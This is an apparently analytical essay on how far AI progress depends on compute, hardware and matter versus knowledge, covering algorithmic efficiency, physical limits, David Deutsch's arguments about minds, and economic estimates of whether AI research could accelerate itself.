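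Ho and colleagues left out models they knew were distilled. MIRI's author included them because a developer trying to catch up can use whatever models already exist. Both choices are reasonable, but including distilled models helps show how much matter a developer needs when it can draw on existing models, not how much it would need without them.

Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled version of the language model BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's ability with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT. Including BERT's own training, the total was 103 per cent. Distillation reduces the hardware needed by everyone who runs the smaller model, but it requires a larger model to be trained first.

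Nobody knows how much of the yearly gain depends on distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger model's outputs, because developers often don't disclose whether they used it. Ho and colleagues got similar results with and without the models they had identified as distilled. That suggests distillation isn't the main cause of the gain, though some of the remaining models may have been distilled too.

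### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some software improvements save little computation unless the developer also has a large computer. Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later looked for the causes by removing recent innovations from a small modern model, one at a time and together. Combined, the innovations had reduced the computation needed for training by less than a factor of ten.

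They think most of the rest came from changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute used. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which can process all the tokens of a training passage in parallel. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Their results, extended to the largest models of 2023, account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and Hoffmann's correction to the scaling laws.

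Epoch AI notes that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues were about 100,000 times smaller than the models they are meant to explain. Their account is still plausible because the advantage of transformers grew steadily across the range they tested. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

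Mertens and colleagues also found that better methods mostly reduced the compute needed for existing abilities, while new abilities came from more compute. The compute that major developers needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold during the study period, but the compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The data end in March 2025, when GPT-4.5 had the top score. GPT-5 later improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so the pattern has exceptions.

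### Facts take up more room than skills

A model's parameters hold both skills and facts. One short method works for every long division problem, but the model needs separate storage for a fact such as the year a particular university opened. Storing that year takes about nine bits if it could be any from 1500 to 2025.

In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published measurements of how many bits of fact a language model can hold. They invented people with random birthdays, employers and home towns, trained models on their biographies and tested what the models could recall. The models held about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion parameters can hold about 250 gigabytes of facts. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of random bits, which contain no pattern to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

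In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of the company Pine AI tested whether newer models hold more facts for their size. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and leaves out any whose answer a model could work out. Across 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of correct answers. If the densing law applied to facts, scores for models of the same size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

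Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. In these models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used for each token. A model can therefore hold more facts without doing more computation per token, but it still needs enough memory to store all its parameters.

Li's work is a single preprint, and models that decline to answer will appear to store fewer facts than they do. Its main result is still to be expected, because unrelated facts are as hard to compress as random telephone numbers.

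### A small core that looks things up

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested in 2025 that developers should build a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that would store little encyclopaedic knowledge, leaving more capacity for reasoning and using tools. If asked when William the Conqueror's reign ended, it would vaguely recognise the name and look up the date.

Moving facts from a model's parameters to a database, leaving a smaller core model, makes sense as a way to save hardware. A parameter that holds 2 bits of fact usually occupies 16 bits of memory, and the model may have to process it for every token it generates. A database can store the same fact more compactly and retrieve it only when needed. But the core must still contain enough knowledge to identify what to look up and interpret what it finds, and nobody has established how little is enough. If the core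 gets credit for answers that rely on the database, the database should count towards the system's size, just as a scholar's library should count towards the scholar's resources.

Very small models can do some kinds of reasoning. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, described the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It improves its answer by applying the same two-layer network repeatedly, using more computing time instead of more parameters. It solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test by Chollet in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. DeepSeek's R1, a general language model about 96,000 times as large, had solved about 16 per cent.

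The tiny model can do only what it was trained to do. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, including one for Sudoku and one for mazes. For ARC-AGI, the training data included the worked examples from the puzzles the network had to solve. The model can't read a question or look up a fact, which a cognitive core would have to do. It would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, as Deep Blue does. The result shows that a few megabytes are enough to solve some difficult puzzles, but it doesn't show how much memory general reasoning needs.

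### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much further effective compute could rise. Forethought, a research organisation, calls it a rough research note. It sets aside human obstacles such as regulation and measures the increase in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude |
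|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 |
| More efficient chips | about 6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | about 14 |

Software and chip efficiency together give 18. Adding more chips raises the total to 23 with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy.

The software estimate starts from a comparison with people. Forethought puts all the learning in a human lifetime at 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain would do in about 30 years at Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second. Before GPT-6 existed, Forethought assumed that OpenAI would train it with 10^29 FLOP. On these figures, people learn with 100,000 times less compute, or five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the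 best possible brain. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with 12 in the middle.

Each of these steps is uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain moves the first figure by two orders of magnitude in either direction. The figure for GPT-6 may be too high. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10^12 FLOP per joule as a reasonable efficiency for 2026, and at that rate a one-gigawatt data centre would need about three years to perform 10^29 FLOP. The comparison also assumes that GPT-6 would be about as able as a person. If it were more able, some of the extra compute would have produced that extra ability rather than being wasted. The figure for a lifetime of learning also leaves out what evolution built into the brain, which Chollet would count as prior knowledge.

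The further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are the weakest part of the estimate, because they rest on untested judgements about better brains and better schooling. Software gains may also depend on hardware, as Gundlach and colleagues argue. If so, a developer with a fixed set of chips might never get all 12 orders of magnitude.

The chip estimate uses the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one must erase at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 erasures per FLOP, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. It estimates that present chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so efficiency could improve by up to 6.5 orders of magnitude. Only about two of those orders of magnitude are possible with the present kind of chip.

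Ten erasures is close to the smallest number possible. An ordinary circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers with hundreds of gates, most of which erase information, so a more realistic limit could be 10 to 100 times lower. The starting point is also uncertain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives about 2 × 10^13 for the newest chips working at peak speed with 4-bit numbers, which is 20 times its general figure for 2026. Reversible computing could go beyond the limit, but chips near the limit, reversible or not, would have to run slowly. A designer would need more of them to do the same work, so an improvement in computing per joule wouldn't always improve computing per kilogram.

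The estimate for chip production is the easiest to check. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and could use 100 times that share. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000. Collecting all the Sun's output would multiply it by another billion. The amount of energy is well known, but the estimate does not account for where the matter for the collectors and chips would come from.

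If the relationship that Ho and colleagues found held across twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, ability would rise by about 4.6 points on their scale, or roughly eight times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That would not make a mind a trillion times as intelligent. Nobody knows whether the relationship would hold that far, because it was found in a small part of that range. But even if Forethought's software figure is too high by several orders of magnitude, today's hardware could support much more capable systems than it does now.

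### Why the hardware keeps growing

Developers have bought more chips, even though better software would let them build the same models with fewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that each year, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold and algorithms have become 2 to 6 times as efficient. If compute keeps growing at that rate until 2030, the largest runs will use about 3,000 times as much as they do now.

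Developers keep adding compute partly because they want the next level of ability sooner than better software alone would provide it. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year, while better software at a fixed level of compute would give about 0.3. Without more compute, progress might have continued at roughly half the speed, and it might have slowed further over time if the largest software gains depend on scale.

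Competition adds to the demand for compute. Good methods tend to spread between companies, so a developer can't rely on them to stay ahead. Mertens and colleagues conclude that companies without growing access to compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier, even if their models keep improving.

Lower prices also lead people to use AI more. Xiao and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022. By August 2024, Google charged 7.5 cents per million tokens for a better model, about 1/267 of the earlier price. If the hardware needed per token fell by the same factor and customers then processed 1,000 times as much text, the companies would need nearly four times as many chips as before.

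## Whether knowledge, not matter, is what minds lack

AI companies buy more chips every year, but a better method can save more hardware than any of them could afford. In *The beginning of infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) makes a similar point about all minds. He argues that explanations can keep improving without end, subject only to the laws of physics, and that when people fail at something physics allows, it is because they don't know how to do it.

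### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch starts from the claim that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be understood. They guess at explanations and criticise the guesses. A good explanation often covers far more than the problem that prompted it. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, accounted for the tides as well as the Moon's orbit. A Fourmilab review of the book takes universality to mean that people can in principle explain everything, either by persisting with guesses and criticism or by building the tools they need, including computers.

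His second premise is that minds of this kind differ only in memory and speed. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only memory or speed, we can add more with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. If we lack something else, he argues, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural. His reply relies on the universality of computation, since a brain with enough time and paper can run any program that another mind could.

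The third premise is that the right knowledge is enough to achieve anything physics allows. If nobody could ever turn hydrogen into a space station, however much they knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and Deutsch argues that its explanation would have to be a law of physics or follow from one. *David Deutsch’s worldview*, a set of reader's notes, describes human bodies as factories for "converting anything into anything that the laws of nature allow".

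If all three premises hold, people can obtain memory, speed and materials once they know how, so knowledge is the only lasting limit apart from physics.

### A cube of empty space

In a passage quoted in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, Deutsch writes that intergalactic space would kill him in seconds, while primeval Oxfordshire might kill him in hours. People can live in Oxfordshire now because they know how to make clothes, houses and crops. Deutsch asks what people would need to live in intergalactic space, and imagines a cube of it the size of the solar system.

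The cube is dark and close to absolute zero, but at one atom per cubic metre, a cube as wide as Neptune's orbit contains about 1.2 billion tonnes of gas, mostly hydrogen. Deutsch argues that this is enough to build a space station for a colony of scientists, who would get both building materials and energy by fusing hydrogen into heavier elements. Fusing all the hydrogen into helium would release as much energy as the world now uses in about 1.3 million years. More gas would drift in as the colony used it. The scientists could also build telescopes and gather evidence from the light of distant galaxies that crosses the cube. The cube therefore has the matter, energy and evidence for open-ended progress, and lacks only the knowledge of how to use them.

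The thought experiment shows that almost any place has enough matter to start a civilisation, but not that a civilisation needs little matter. The gas in the cube weighs about 100 times as much as all living human brains. Even somebody who arrived with all the necessary knowledge would need machines to start collecting it. A solid scoop 1,000 kilometres across, moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light, would collect only about 120 grams of hydrogen a year. A magnetic field, the kind of improvement Deutsch has in mind, might gather charged gas from a far wider area with much less equipment, but it would still take some matter to build.

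### Whether people can understand everything

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that every kind of mind is limited in the concepts it can form. A mind is "cognitively closed" to something if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it, however long it thinks. Rats are closed to things that monkeys can grasp, and McGinn sees no reason why people should be an exception.

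McGinn's main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. We know about consciousness through introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain, and about the brain through our senses, which reveal only objects in space. A theory built to explain what the senses reveal would never need to mention consciousness. He concludes that the link is a natural fact whose explanation human minds can't reach.

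Deutsch's charge of appealing to the supernatural doesn't fit McGinn, who thinks an explanation exists. Universality is a better reply. If some other mind could grasp the link, a person with enough paper could run that mind's program. But people can follow a program without understanding what it does. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man who doesn't know Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules for arranging the characters. Deutsch's argument works only if people can understand the results as well as produce them.

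The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in 1995 that monkeys can't understand the questions of quantum physics, whereas people can state the questions that McGinn thinks they can never answer. This is encouraging but not decisive, because someone can ask a question without having the concepts needed to answer it. The ancient Greeks could ask what the stars were made of long before anyone knew how to find out from the spectrum of starlight. They needed more knowledge rather than a better kind of brain. Nobody can tell in advance whether a question that is still open can also be answered with more knowledge or is permanently beyond human minds.

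Bostrom's case for qualitatively better minds starts from abilities that some people lack. A person with amusia, for example, may be highly intelligent but unable to recognise a tune. Bostrom infers that some talents need specialised circuits as well as general intelligence, so there may be useful talents that no human has. A mind with such a talent might be better organised than a human brain without being larger or having more computing power.

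Deutsch could answer that a computer can supply a missing talent. Software can already name a tune for someone with amusia, although it can't let them hear the tune as other people do. The name may be enough for achieving goals. This makes the first premise more plausible for people with computers than for brains alone, but then the computers count as part of what the mind uses. Their memory would also have to keep growing, since Legg's theorem rules out a fixed program that can learn sequences of every complexity.

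### A billionfold difference in speed

Suppose two minds are identical except that one runs a billion times as fast. Given unlimited time, they can solve the same problems. But the fast mind would need only 2.5 seconds to think everything the slow one thinks in an 80-year life. A problem that took the fast mind a year would take the slow one a billion years, by which time the brightening Sun will probably have made the Earth uninhabitable.

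How much the speed helps depends on the problem. If a mind can only try secret keys one by one, being a billion times as fast lets it search keys only about 30 bits longer in the same time. If the work grows as the cube of the problem's size, the same speedup lets it handle problems 1,000 times as large. A billionfold speedup therefore changes what a mind can eventually work out only in degree, but it can determine whether the mind achieves a goal before a deadline.

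Under Deutsch's second premise, people may still need more speed and memory, but they can add both with machines. Those machines need matter and energy. The premise also omits differences between programs, such as the slow and fast route planners, which ran on the same computer with the same speed and memory. Deutsch would count the better program as knowledge. That is reasonable, but it makes part of his conclusion true by definition, because any gain from rearranging a mind's existing matter then counts as a gain in knowledge.

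### Fifty thousand years with similar brains

People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours. A child from that time, raised today, would probably learn to read and do algebra as easily as anyone else. People now achieve far more than their ancestors did, and larger brains can't be the reason.

According to *David Deutsch's worldview*, Deutsch thinks most societies before the Enlightenment stayed largely static. Times Higher Education's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* reports that he rejects geography and climate as explanations for the West's dominance. He contrasts open societies such as Athens, where people could criticise and innovate, with closed ones such as Sparta, which suppressed change. The two cities had similar climates and the same kind of brains, which favours his explanation, but they also differed in trade and wealth. In 1800 China had about 30 times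 as many people as Britain, but the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, so a large number of brains isn't enough to start one.

Population size still seems to matter. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed in both by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. More people can have more ideas, and each idea can benefit everyone who hears of it. But Kremer had only a few regions to compare, and they also differed in their crops and animals.

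Records and instruments grew along with the population, so whether progress required more matter depends on what we count. The table is based on a population of one million 50,000 years ago, though estimates vary widely.

| What the account includes | 50,000 years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| One person's brain | 1.4 kilograms | 1.4 kilograms |
| Everyone's brains | 1,400 tonnes | about 11 million tonnes |
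| Everything people have made and still use | very little | about 1.1 trillion tonnes |

The last figure comes from a 2020 estimate by Emily Elhacham and colleagues. Most of it is concrete, gravel and other building material that has little to do with thinking. Knowledge explains the whole gain if we count only one brain, but across the civilisation knowledge and matter grew together, so we can't tell from history how far people would have got with the knowledge alone. A modern physicist relies on thousands of colleagues, a university and a laboratory, as well as the knowledge in textbooks.

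### What it takes to gain knowledge

A mind must learn about the world from observations, and more thinking can't extract information that the observations don't contain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a superintelligence could come up with general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three video frames of a falling apple, though he didn't claim it would know the theory was true. Newton's theory would fit the frames just as well, and astronomers needed observations such as those of the 1919 solar eclipse to favour Einstein's. More observations help, but slowly, since halving the random error in an average takes four times as many measurements.

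Some observations also need large equipment. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015, using two instruments with arms four kilometres long. Experiments can take a long time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training a leading AI model can take three months or more, and that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slow, noisy or costly tests.

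A mind that has data needs computation to find patterns in them and memory to store what it finds. The minimum energy physics requires to learn each bit is tiny, but experiments and computation use far more in practice.

A mind that knows a lot can skip some experiments by predicting their results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked language models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments. Guessing that each score would match the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and they think the lowest possible error is 0.21. The best models have closed about half of that gap. Repeating an experiment with a different random start changes its score, and no amount of knowledge lets a model predict that change.

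### Chollet and Yudkowsky on culture and brains

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, which would design better ones still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Chollet disagreed in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), arguing that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, which also includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. Children who grow up without human contact don't acquire most human abilities, and people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things.

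Chollet concludes that a better brain would soon run into the limits of its surroundings. Most of what people can do depends on books, tools and institutions, and designing a more intelligent machine takes a whole civilisation. He also thinks science already improves itself by producing tools for more science, yet progresses at a roughly steady rate despite exponentially growing effort.

Yudkowsky replied later that year, accepting that minds need an environment but denying that the environment sets a ceiling close to human ability. Humans and chimpanzees live on the same planet, but only humans went to the Moon. In another 2017 essay, he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the AlphaGo version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

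Both are partly right. Children raised without culture show that a human brain isn't enough on its own, but neither is culture. In the late 1940s and 1950s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and she learned to say only about four words. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rules of Go completely describe its world. It could therefore run millions of experiments inside a computer, which nobody can do with a new drug.

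Yudkowsky had put the dispute in a form that evidence could settle in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much a mind gains when it reinvests its thinking in improving itself. Suppose each improvement leads to further improvements worth k times as much. The total is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

which comes to 1/(1 − k) if k is less than 1. With k at 0.5, the first gain eventually doubles. With k at 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky thought that returns might be high, partly because human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees and evolution had found it worthwhile to keep enlarging them.

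### Ideas getting harder to find

Chollet's point about science has some support from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each contributes. Chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s, but they now need about 18 times as many researchers to do it as they did then. Each researcher's contribution has therefore halved roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

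Today's researchers know more and have better tools than those of the 1970s, so later improvements must be harder. Part of the decline arises because Bloom and colleagues count each doubling as equal progress, although going from two billion transistors to four billion adds far more than going from 2,000 to 4,000.

AI research has also used up some of its easy gains, each of which can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. If each further piece of knowledge takes more research, then making up a shortage of knowledge requires more researchers, and so more brains or chips.

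### Whether AI research can speed up without more chips

AI systems that can do research could serve as those extra researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need as much computing power as today's. The dispute is over whether such systems could keep accelerating AI progress by improving software alone. Economists and AI researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

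The extra researchers would have to outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that each doubling of total research effort has produced 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of software efficiency. Progress would accelerate at any figure above one if AI systems do all the research and nothing else holds them back. At the estimated rates, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

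The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take compute. Tom Davidson examines it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a formula from economics:

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is research compute and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, with both set to 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, and progress can be no faster than 2^(−1/ρ), however much thinking researchers add.

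| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times as much thinking | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | no maximum |

Studies of other industries estimate ρ at between −1.2 and −0.15, with an estimate of −0.4 for American manufacturing. Davidson thinks it is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. He argues that those studies examined the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and that unlimited superintelligent researchers would surely speed up progress more than sixfold. They could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small tests. More efficient software would also let them run more experiments of a given kind on the same chips.

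A critic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that better software doesn't allow more of them. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has already fallen sharply, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute for ten years, yet software progress hasn't slowed. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. In a 2025 paper, Davidson and Houlden set a lower bar, giving about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

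Davidson's range for ρ is a judgement about systems that don't exist yet. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers and compute replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), from how the companies' mix of staff and compute changed as wages rose and computing became cheaper. Compute is a bottleneck if the elasticity is below 1, but if it is above 1, thinking can replace compute without a limit on speed.

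The estimate was 2.58 with one model and about zero with the other. The first model measures compute in FLOP. As FLOP got cheaper, companies bought many more of them per employee, which suggests that compute and labor are substitutes. The second model measures compute in experiments as large as the company's biggest training runs. These experiments became more expensive because the runs grew faster than computing prices fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that researchers can't do without them.

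The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second model, this assumption means the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The data could then hardly have shown people replacing experiments, so the near-zero result is weak evidence for a bottleneck.

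Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measured the strength of the feedback as a whole. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of AI ability, and multiply three numbers:

- Software efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year, so the return on research is about 1.
- Each 1 per cent rise in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, which enters the calculation as 6.5.
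- The third number is how much each extra point raises research productivity.

Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product is more than 1, so each point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its model Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI help had no clear benefit, and the arrival of Claude Opus 4.8. If the engineers were right, each point made them about 9 per cent more productive, which is less than the 15 per cent required. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit.

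At 9 per cent, the product is about 0.56. If that were k in Yudkowsky's sum, each gain would level off at about 2.3 times its original size. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise as models improve, because GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides the feedback into the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks. If only the share rises, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Those tasks cap how much research is possible even with unlimited chips. For an explosion, both this cap and the AI labour supplied by existing chips must more than double each time cumulative research doubles. The best estimates are 3.45 doublings for the cap and 1.07 for AI labour, so AI labour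 only just meets the condition. Allowing for uncertainty, an explosion happens in 49 per cent of simulations. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't resolve the objection that Davidson examined.

Jaffe and Sherburn provide some direct evidence on that objection. In eight research tasks, an AI model or a human expert chose the experiments, and a second AI system ran them on a single chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the best expert's results 2.3 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Good judgement can therefore save a lot of experimental compute.

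The tasks were small, though, with quick and clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of them, the two models they tested became about half as efficient relative to experts who had been able to use it. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. They found no case where a model had invented a component that wasn't already in the research literature. If progress comes to depend on new ideas of that kind, we may learn little about it from these results.

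| Source | What it estimated | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year | 10 to 40 per cent | Rests on judgement |
| Whitfill and Wu | Whether researchers can replace compute | Yes in one model, no in the other | Assumes a fixed share of research compute |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Research gain for each point of AI ability | 9 per cent, when 15 is needed | Relies on engineers' own reports |
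| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Whether AI labour can grow fast enough | Yes in 49 per cent of simulations | Leaves out compute for experiments |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Compute saved by choosing experiments well | 2.3 times for the best model | Small tasks with clear scores |

These results are compatible because they answer different questions. The feedback can be too weak today but become strong enough later, and AI labour can grow fast enough but still run short of compute for experiments. The best evidence about the present comes from Cunningham and colleagues, and it indicates that AI research isn't yet accelerating on its own. The evidence about the future is much weaker, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide their compute or how large an experiment must be to be useful.

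### When knowledge is the bottleneck and when matter or energy is

One way to test whether a mind lacks knowledge or matter is to give it the missing information and nothing else. If it then succeeds, it lacked knowledge. The van's computer needed only a new map, and an AI company with a wasteful training method might need only a better method. Knowledge alone can be enough when physics allows the goal and the mind's existing matter could do much more than it does.

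A mind with a good method needs more matter if it runs out of memory or can't finish in time even with all its hardware at work. If it has enough hardware but can't power or cool it at the speed it needs, energy is the limit, though with enough time it could run the hardware more slowly.

A mind often lacks knowledge that it can get only with more equipment. Nobody could have confirmed gravitational waves in 1916 by thinking harder, because detecting them took 16 kilometres of detector arms. Similarly, AI researchers may be unable to find some methods without very large training runs. In such cases matter limits how fast the first discoverer can learn, but not those who come later, such as a student who can now read about the discovery of gravitational waves on a single page.
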